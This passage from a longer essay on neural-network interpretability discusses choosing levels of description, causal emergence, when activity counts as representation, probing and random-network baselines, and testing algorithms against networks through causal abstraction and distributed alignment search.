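In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for usually choosing a level arbitrarily, for example because previous studies used it. They suggest looking for units that match a well-supported account of the task. Their framework adds a fourth level to Marr's three for "primitives", the basic operations and representations that make up an algorithm. They illustrate the framework with factual recall.

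| Level | Description of factual recall |
|---|---|
| Computational problem | Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", supply the missing attribute, "Paris" |
| Algorithm | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to both together; combine the scores; choose the highest |
| Primitives | Pairs of vectors called keys and values, in which the key detects a pattern and the value supplies associated information |
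| Implementation | Vectors in an MLP layer's first weight matrix act as keys, and the corresponding vectors in its second matrix act as values |

Each row limits what the others can contain. Together, the rows imply that some vectors in the first matrix should respond strongly to tokens that name the subject, and that the corresponding vectors in the second matrix should promote the subject's attributes. If either prediction fails, at least one row is wrong, and Vilas and colleagues recommend revising the other rows to fit its replacement. They also want tests that would probably fail if the proposed mechanism didn't exist.

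The idea of matching levels comes from neuroscience. Theories of speech recognition had long held that the brain must divide sound into segments. To find out how, researchers found it useful to ignore the detailed wiring of circuits and study rhythms in the activity of groups of neurons. Jonas and Kording had no theory connecting the rhythms in their chip to a task, and they learned little from them. The same kind of unit can therefore be useful in one system but not in another. A good match is still not proof, since Méloux and colleagues found many ways to match a small network to the same algorithm.

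Mueller and colleagues compare the units researchers use to explain a model's behaviour. Much of the trade-off is between units that are easy to search and units that are easy to interpret.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer | There are few to test, so it is a good place to start | It contains many features and reveals little about how the network encodes or uses them |
| Neuron | Researchers can test every one without a prior hypothesis | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
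| Group of neurons | It can capture information that several neurons share | There are too many groups to test, and concepts may still not line up with neurons |
| Attention head | Heads are far fewer than neurons and often capture relations between tokens | Most have several roles, and other heads may compensate when one is ablated |
| Subspace | It can capture a variable spread across many neurons | Finding it usually takes a specific hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computing |
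| Direction | It is often easier to interpret than a neuron | Researchers must train something extra to find it, which can introduce errors |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to know where in a model something happens can search through layers or neurons. Someone with a definite hypothesis about the algorithm can look for a subspace that plays the role of each variable. They recommend that someone who wants to explain behaviour without a strong hypothesis start with fine-grained units, such as directions, found by an unsupervised method. Evidence for these recommendations is limited, because most studies compare a method only with others that use the same kind of unit, and researchers disagree about what counts as success.

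### Discovering the level from data

Researchers may not need to choose a level first if unsupervised methods can find one from the data. Dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, is the best-known attempt. McCoy et al. and Vilas et al. object that unsupervised methods also rest on assumptions about which parts of a network to study and what form the units take.

Such assumptions can change which level a method finds. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and four common states, (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). A method that sorts the states into two groups by distance will put (0, 0) with (0, 2) and (3, 0) with (3, 2), so it groups them by the first neuron. If we double the weights and offset that feed the second neuron and halve the weight on its output, the network still computes the same function, but the states become (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The same method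 then groups them by the second neuron.

The objection has limits, however. Researchers who assume that units are directions, only a few of which are active at a time, assume much less than a list of concepts, and they can check what they find against the network's behaviour. A method that took the outgoing weights into account could also correct for the doubling in the example. When researchers discover a level, they choose a standard for good levels instead of choosing the level directly, which is progress if the standard is easier to defend than any particular list of units.

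Vilas and colleagues are more pessimistic, because neuroscientists have already tried working upwards from the details. Researchers on large brain-mapping projects hoped that regularities in the wiring would reveal how the brain produces its abilities, and critics say they promised too much. One difficulty is that a part of the brain rarely corresponds to exactly one step in an account of what the brain does. Researchers studying artificial networks have one advantage, because they can repeat an experiment on the same network as often as they like.

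### Calculating the level

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a measure for comparing levels. He introduced the approach with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (2013), and developed it in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017). An experimenter puts a system into each of its $n$ states equally often and measures how much information the chosen state gives about the next one. This quantity is called effective information:

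$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(j \mid do(i))\,\log_2 \frac{p(j \mid do(i))}{\bar{p}(j)}.$$

Here $p(j \mid do(i))$ is the probability that the system moves to state $j$ after the experimenter sets it to state $i$, and $\bar{p}(j)$ is the average of this probability over all starting states. The measure is high when each state has predictable effects and different states have different effects. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser description, which treats several states as one, scores higher than the detailed description.

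One example is a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, with equal probability, and from D it stays at D. Averaged over the four starting states, each next state has a probability of 1/4. Setting the system to A, B or C therefore gives $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits, of information about the next state, and setting it to D gives $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The effective information is the average, (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits. If A, B and C are treated as a single state, X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D. The effective information is then 1 bit, so the coarser description is better by Hoel's measure.

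The gain depends on how often the experimenter sets the system to each state. The experimenter uses D a quarter of the time in the detailed description and half the time in the coarser one. If the experimenter also used D half the time in the detailed description, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the result would also be 1 bit, and the coarser description would have no advantage. Grouping states cannot increase the information as long as the experimenter chooses the underlying states with the same frequencies. Hoel compares changing the level to choosing a code for a communication channel. At a good level, setting the system to each state equally often gets closer to the most information that the system could carry.

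Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that the equal frequencies come from outside the system. They add that an instruction like "set the system to X" is ambiguous between A, B and C. The ambiguity is harmless in the example because all three have the same effects, but Hoel's method can also group states whose effects differ and average over the differences. Joe Dewhurst argues in *Causal Emergence from Effective Information* (2021) that the measure supports only epistemic emergence, in which the higher level is more informative to investigators but adds no causes of its own.

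Applying Hoel's measure to a neural network would also require choosing in advance how to divide continuous activations into states and what range to cover. The measure can rank levels only after someone has supplied this detailed starting description. The number of possible groupings to search is also enormous. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, and a layer of just 20 on–off neurons has more than a million states. A level that is good for predicting the next state may also not be the one at which states represent anything. Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), divides causal contributions among several scales instead of looking for a single best one.

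### Revising the level

Under this argument, researchers can still start with a rough guess and improve it. Marr did this himself. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes, then concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use it. They replaced it with a second algorithm, which the evidence supported better, but kept their account of the problem that both were meant to solve. Vilas and colleagues recommend the same approach for neural networks, and suggest that incomplete explanations are useful as long as researchers keep filling the gaps.

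Revision works only if researchers can tell that something is wrong. The methods Jonas and Kording tried on their chip did not obviously fail, and someone who didn't know how the chip worked might have gone on refining the results for years. Mueller and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that test a hypothesis about a network's algorithm. A poor score shows that the hypothesis doesn't fit, but not which part to change. Researchers are more likely to notice that a level of description is bad if they compare it with another level on the same task.

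### Can several levels be right?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a standard for when a higher-level description captures something real. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. His example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent are flipped, an ideal code can record the exceptions in about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the blocks. At 10 per cent the exceptions take about 422 bits, and at 50 per cent they take all 900, so there is no longer a pattern.

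Two people looking at the same data may prefer different patterns, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with few. Dennett accepts that both patterns can be real and that the choice between them depends on what each person wants to do. He also uses the example of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict that, if nothing gets in its way, it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without calculating the state of any cell. Dennett thinks that beliefs are real in a similar way, as patterns that make people's behaviour much easier to predict.

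*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* extends this idea to learning, and argues that people build their internal models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. If so, the patterns people find natural depend partly on what they sense. A network trained on different data might have learned to use patterns that people would not think to look for.

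We can accept several levels without accepting every description. Floridi calls his position pluralism without relativism, and thinks that people can rank levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the data, and how well they explain and predict. He also requires descriptions at different levels to be consistent. "The light is amber" is compatible with a wavelength of 590 nanometres but not with 530, which is green. Similarly, a description of a network in terms of neurons and another in terms of directions can both be true, but if they imply different outputs after the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

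This is the most convincing reply to the demand for a single level, but the argument's logical point still holds, because each description has to make clear which level it uses. Dennett's standard is also too weak to settle what a system represents, since a pattern such as a glider in the Game of Life can be real without representing anything.

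## When does a pattern of activity count as a representation?

A glider in the Game of Life carries information about its earlier positions, but it doesn't represent anything, because nothing on the grid uses it to stand for something else. A neural network's activations also carry information about many things, but the network may use only some of that information.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content (what it is about) from its vehicle (the internal state that carries the content). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, so a feature can be a dog's snout in a photograph or the neuron that responds to it. Choosing a level of description narrows the possible vehicles, but it doesn't show that any of them has content.

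### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often look for content by decoding. For example, a scanner measures activity in many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while someone looks at stripes tilted one way or the other. Researchers train a classifier to predict the tilt from the voxel readings, then test it on new trials. If it does better than chance, the readings contain information about tilt.

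Many researchers take successful decoding of information from a brain region as strong evidence that the region represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

The case for the dictum depends on using a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A single neuron can do roughly the same, so if the classifier can extract the tilt, perhaps a downstream neuron can too. Researchers reject the inference for non-linear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not use.

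Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy as well, because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. The primary visual cortex, V1, certainly represents orientation, and classifiers can decode it from there, but nobody is sure how they do so. The columns of neurons that code for orientation are narrower than a typical voxel. The classifier may be using small biases in how the voxels sample the columns, biases in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch.

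Motion shows even more clearly that successful decoding is a poor guide to what a brain region represents. Most cells in the region called V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study, a classifier was right 86 per cent of the time with readings from V1 and only 65 per cent with readings from V5/MT+. Nor does a failure to decode show that a representation is absent. In part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons show a strong representation of face identity that researchers could not decode from scanner data.

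Some of these problems come from the scanner's coarse resolution and don't arise in an artificial network, where researchers have every activation and the next layer does compute weighted sums. But the main objection still applies, because a linear probe could perfectly separate the states (3, 4) and (4, 2) in the earlier two-neuron example even though both have the same effect on the rest of that network.

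### Four criteria and an apple

If decoding isn't enough, researchers can look for the four properties set out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026), which neuroscientists already appeal to. In the paper's example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, and researchers want to know whether a neural response $r$ represents ripeness, $s$. Other features, such as colour, are denoted $n$. Entropy, $H$, measures how uncertain a variable is, and the mutual information $I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s \mid r)$ measures how much the response reduces uncertainty about ripeness.

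| Criterion | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much does the response tell us about ripeness? | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does ripeness explain? | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ |
| Invariance | At a given ripeness, is the response unaffected by colour? | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$ |
| Functional use | Do later processes get their information about ripeness from the response? | Intervene on the response |

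Sensitivity and specificity can differ. Suppose half the apples are ripe and the response has four equally common strengths, two that occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. The response then predicts ripeness perfectly, so its sensitivity is 1. But it has 2 bits of entropy and ripeness accounts for only one of them, so its specificity is 0.5.

Sensitivity alone can mislead, as colour shows. Suppose half the apples are red, 80 per cent of the red ones are ripe, and 20 per cent of the green ones are. A response that depends only on colour still reduces uncertainty about ripeness from 1 bit to 0.72, so its sensitivity is 0.28. But among red apples alone, it gives no information about ripeness. Its invariance is also zero, because it still changes with colour among ripe apples. Researchers can discover this only if they think to measure colour, and preferably use a variety of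 apple that can be green when ripe. So the result depends on which alternative contents they consider.

Functional use is causal, so correlation cannot establish it. Activity might spill over from the response into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. That area would carry information about ripeness and predict whether the participant eats the apple. Testing for functional use therefore requires changing the activity directly. For example, stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion makes monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction.

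Pohl and colleagues set no threshold for any of these properties and don't offer them as a definition of representation. They suggest that their measures would also suit artificial networks. The measures would be easier to interpret there in one respect, because a network that runs without randomness has no noise. Any variation that one property of the input doesn't explain must then come from other properties of the input. But activations are continuous, which makes entropy awkward to define, and researchers usually measure variance instead.

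### Why error is the hard test

People also disagree about how many of these properties a representation needs. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three concepts of representation. On the most permissive, a state represents anything it carries information about. The second is stricter and requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could read. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could read it. On the third, the system must actually use the state.

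These concepts differ most in how they treat misrepresentation. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. Suppose a face-selective area of the brain responded to such sockets exactly as it does to faces. If representing is just carrying information, the area represents "a face or something that looks like one", and its response is not a mistake. Any false alarm can be included in what the state represents in this way, so the state can never be wrong. We can count the response as an error only if we say that the area's function is to detect faces.

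We can also identify errors by looking at how a system uses a state. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the visual scene, will at first reach to one side of an object. Their visual system still contains accurate information about where the object is, and Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, locate the mistake in how the rest of the system uses that information. We still need a standard for what the reach was supposed to achieve. Baker and colleagues include such a standard in their four criteria, requiring some account of what a state is for that specifies when it misrepresents.

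In animals, evolution is a plausible source of the standard by which an internal state counts as right or wrong. In artificial networks, the obvious candidate is training. This works well for a classifier of handwritten digits, where a state is wrong if it makes the network answer "seven" to a picture labelled three. It works less well for a language model trained to predict text, because predicting a novel or a lie may require a state that stands for something false.

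The Othello network does fairly well on this test. When researchers put a false board into its activations, its moves fit that board, as we would expect from a misrepresentation. But the researchers caused this error themselves, and the evidence would be stronger if the network's spontaneous mistakes also followed from errors in its internal board.

### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs with known labels, such as sentences with singular or plural subjects, and record one layer's activations $h$ each time. A logistic probe then estimates the probability of a plural subject as

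$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to give the correct labels higher probabilities, while the network itself stays fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

The probe's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, also gives an estimate of sensitivity. If guessing from the label frequencies has an average error of 1 bit per sentence and the probe has an average error of 0.4 bits, the layer's sensitivity is at least 0.6 bits. A better probe might find more, so a simple probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

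No layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself does, so a probe with unlimited power could work out the subject's grammatical number from the raw text. A powerful probe's success on a layer's activations therefore wouldn't show that the layer represents number, because the probe could have worked it out itself.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe has memorised its answers. In a control task for parts of speech, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. For example, "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 92 on the control, and another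 scores 94 and 65, the second is much better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, even though it is slightly less accurate.

Even a selective probe can find properties that the network doesn't need. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed this in 2021 with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't require. In some experiments, they did so even when those properties varied at random in the training data. Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. *Use and usability* mentions a similar case in vision, where a linear probe could read an object's pose from the middle layers of a network trained only to name the object's category.

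A network may use information even if the answer doesn't require it. For example, an image network may have to separate an object's pose from its shape to identify its category. Researchers can test this by removing the decodable information from the activations and checking whether the network's answers get worse.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions. The analysis had tested so many voxels, without correcting for the number of tests, that some passed by chance.

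*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probes, sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits, and methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the paper's demonstration, an untrained copy of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could partly predict which it was. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Effects that look large compared with guessing but are no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with.

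The comparison with the salmon is not quite right for probes. A dead fish's brain contains no information about the photographs, but an untrained network's activations contain plenty about its input, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A probe that succeeds on such a network has found real information, but its success doesn't show that the network learned to compute the property.

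The remedy is a statistical test that uses random networks as the baseline. Researchers measure some statistic $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. They then randomise the weights $B$ times, apply the same method to each random network, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \geq T_{\mathrm{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

A small value means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a short test can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

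The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Trained model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is distinguishable, though all of them easily beat guessing |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers do better, by much less than they beat guessing |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | The final layers do better |

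In the last task, the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Much of the model's "map of the world" was therefore already in its word vectors. The film-review result is tentative because the trained model's advantage over random networks grew in later layers, and a larger study might find a real difference. Passing the test also doesn't show that a network uses the information it encodes.

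*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allowed, and how they measured error, then report how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers would report all of them.

More data won't always narrow the choice of description. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces this behaviour, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly for every such intervention.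 In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try.

### Why simple features dominate

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that, once a property has passed these checks, it is a mistake to judge its importance by how much of the activity it explains. The evidence comes from experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

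In the basic experiment, a small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and reported two properties through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both right on new inputs. The researchers examined the last hidden layer, where the two properties have equivalent roles, since each output is simply a weighted sum of that layer's activations. For each property $f$, they used a linear regression to predict the activations $\phi$ from the property, and measured the share of variance it explained:

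$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \phi - \hat{\phi}_f \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \phi - \bar{\phi} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{\phi}_f$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average activation vector.

The easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. A plot of the layer's two largest components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one, so anyone who relied on the plot would have missed half of what the network does. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the layer was highly sensitive to both properties but much more specific to the easy one.

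The hard property's small share still affected the network's answers. The researchers subtracted the average pattern for one value of a property from the average pattern for the other value, and added multiples of the difference to the activations. This flipped the network's answers about that property, but didn't change its answers about the other property unless the addition was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change, as expected of a weaker signal.

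Lampinen and colleagues traced most of the gap to two causes. First, networks learn simple properties sooner, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more of its activity. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard property in several ways, which spread its activity over different directions. For example, to decide whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd, a network may first separate the 16 possible input patterns in various ways. When the researchers counted all the variance that these patterns explained and also trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

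They then varied other things that have little to do with a property's role. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, properties reported earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance, as did properties with more possible values. The bias does not always favour simpler properties. In one experiment with image networks called ResNets, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour more easily. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction.

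### One layer, two answers

A hypothetical layer with two neurons shows how these measures depend on the level of description. The layer encodes two binary properties, one easy and one hard.

| Easy property | Hard property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Present | Absent | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Absent | Present | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Absent | Absent | 1 | 3 | −2 |

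If the four cases are equally common, the easy property explains 90 per cent of each neuron's variance and the hard one 10 per cent. No single cutoff on either neuron identifies the hard property correctly in more than three cases out of four. Taken individually, then, both neurons look like noisy detectors of the easy property. The direction in the last column varies only with the hard property, so it fully meets the criteria of sensitivity, specificity and invariance.

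Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in their trained network. Most of its neurons responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one. But moving the activations along a single direction changed only the network's answer about the hard property. Similarly, single neurons in the brain's V1 area change their response with an image's contrast, but researchers can decode orientation from the whole population regardless of contrast.

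Neither description of the invented layer is false, but functional use can favour one of them, depending on what the network computes next. If an output unit subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, the network reads the hard property from a direction that a survey of single neurons would miss. If the only output adds the two neurons, the hard property cancels out, and a probe that found it would be decoding something the network never uses.

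## How can a higher-level description be tested against the network?

A direction that a network uses is only one step in its computation, and researchers often want to describe the whole sequence. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it adds a and b first, then c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that adds b and c first gives the same totals. The two networks differ only in what happens when an experimenter changes an intermediate value.

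Causal abstraction uses this difference as a test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes a network's low-level workings rather than being merely a plausible story.

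### Translating between a network and an algorithm

In this theory, an algorithm is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. In the example, the inputs are a, b and c, the intermediate variable is S = a + b, and the output is S + c. A network is a much longer list of the same kind, with activations as its variables.

To compare the two, researchers need a translation $\tau$ that turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and a translation $\omega$ that turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a requirement that, for a network $N$ and an algorithm $A$, amounts to

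$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. That is too strict if the network stores a variable along a direction that shares neurons with other variables. Researchers therefore often apply an alignment map first, which is a reversible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates.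 A simple example is a rotation of the axes. Each variable then gets its own group of coordinates. Because the map is reversible, an experimenter can change one coordinate and convert the result back into activations.

### Swapping an intermediate value

The standard intervention, called an interchange intervention, gives part of a network the activations it would have had for a different input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain it with the addition example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. For (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with the 9 from the other run, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

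Suppose researchers think a group of neurons holds a + b in a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the group's activations. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the group's activations with the saved values, and let the later layers finish. If the output is 12, the result fits their hypothesis. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use the group, 15 that the group holds the sum of all three numbers, and 9 that it holds only a or only b. Because the last two possibilities give the same output, researchers need another swap to distinguish them. Saving the activations from (4, 7, 6) instead would give 9 if the group held only a and 11 if it held only b.

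Researchers run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score is low if the network ignores the neurons. It can also distinguish between networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two language models to judge how pairs of logically complicated sentences relate. One, based on BERT, was right 88 per cent of the time, and its internal states partly matched the steps of a logical algorithm for the task. The other was right 46 per cent of the time and showed no such match.

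A higher-level description often matches the network only partially. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it added three numbers between 1 and 10. The researchers scored several candidate descriptions at each layer: the model had added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. They treat such candidates as partially faithful and propose combining them.

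### Learning where to look

Early studies looked for each variable by testing one group of neurons after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which instead learns a rotation of the activation space.

Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Its two neurons compute

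$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. If we run the algorithm on (0, 1) and replace its first stored value with the one from (1, 1), it should answer yes.

Suppose the first neuron holds the first value. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 for (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If we replace the first neuron's value for (0, 1) with its value for (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers no and the algorithm fails the test. But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we swap the first of these coordinates instead and rotate again, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers yes. The algorithm therefore passes the test when we use directions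 as the units instead of neurons.

In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search begins with an arbitrary rotation $R$ and performs swaps of the form

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\right),$$

where $P_1$ keeps the few rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the rest. After each batch of swaps, it adjusts $R$ to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers still have to supply the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the last of these too.

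In the main experiment, a small network took four objects as input and determined whether the first and second pairs had the same relation. For example, A, A, B, B is true because both pairs match, and A, B, C, C is false because only one does. The table gives the IIA for three possible algorithms in a network with 16 neurons per layer, where chance is 50 per cent.

| What the algorithm computes first | Learned rotation, layer 1 | Best group of neurons, layer 1 | Learned rotation, layer 3 |
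|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 64% | 50% |
| Nothing; it only copies the first object | 52% | 50% | 51% |

The rotation found a structure that the search through neurons missed, and it did not make every algorithm fit. But these scores come from the data used to learn the rotations, so they probably overstate the fit somewhat.

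A description can also get a perfect score when the model uses a simpler mechanism. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Its IIA was 100 per cent. But a second rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The "pair matches" variable in the small network did not split in this way.

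The method never beat chance on small networks with random weights. Its score rose on random networks whose hidden layers were far wider than the input, because those layers had more accidental structure that a rotation could isolate.

### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, not just a rotation, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The result concerns the version of causal abstraction that researchers test in practice, in which the swapped values must come from real inputs or earlier swaps.

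| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs could be put in a numbered list | True of text and of digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision |
| In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output |
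| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with one to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network gives the right answers | Usual, since people rarely study a network on a task it cannot do |

To see how the proof works, suppose that the addition network actually adds b and c first. Each input has its own activation vector, so we can define an alignment map one input at a time. We give the vector for (1, 2, 3) a first coordinate of 3, give the vector for (4, 5, 6) a first coordinate of 9, and use the spare coordinates to record which input produced the vector. An experimenter then swaps the 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination of coordinates, so we can choose which activations it maps back to, and we pick ones that make the network output 12. The third assumption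 guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues repeat this kind of construction layer by layer, for every possible swap.

The resulting score is perfect even though the network never adds a and b, because we added them ourselves when we built the map. The spare coordinates play much the same role as the input memory that made implementation trivial again in Chalmers's discussion of automata.

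### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared using no map, which treats individual neurons as the units, with using a linear map, which is essentially a rotation, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the experiment on matching pairs. With linear maps, the scores again fell in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer holds the variables there in a usable form. The scores were nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so a conclusion about where the network computes something depended on the kind of map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 per cent on networks with random weights. However, the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 per cent, which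 Sutter and colleagues think is because their map was too small.

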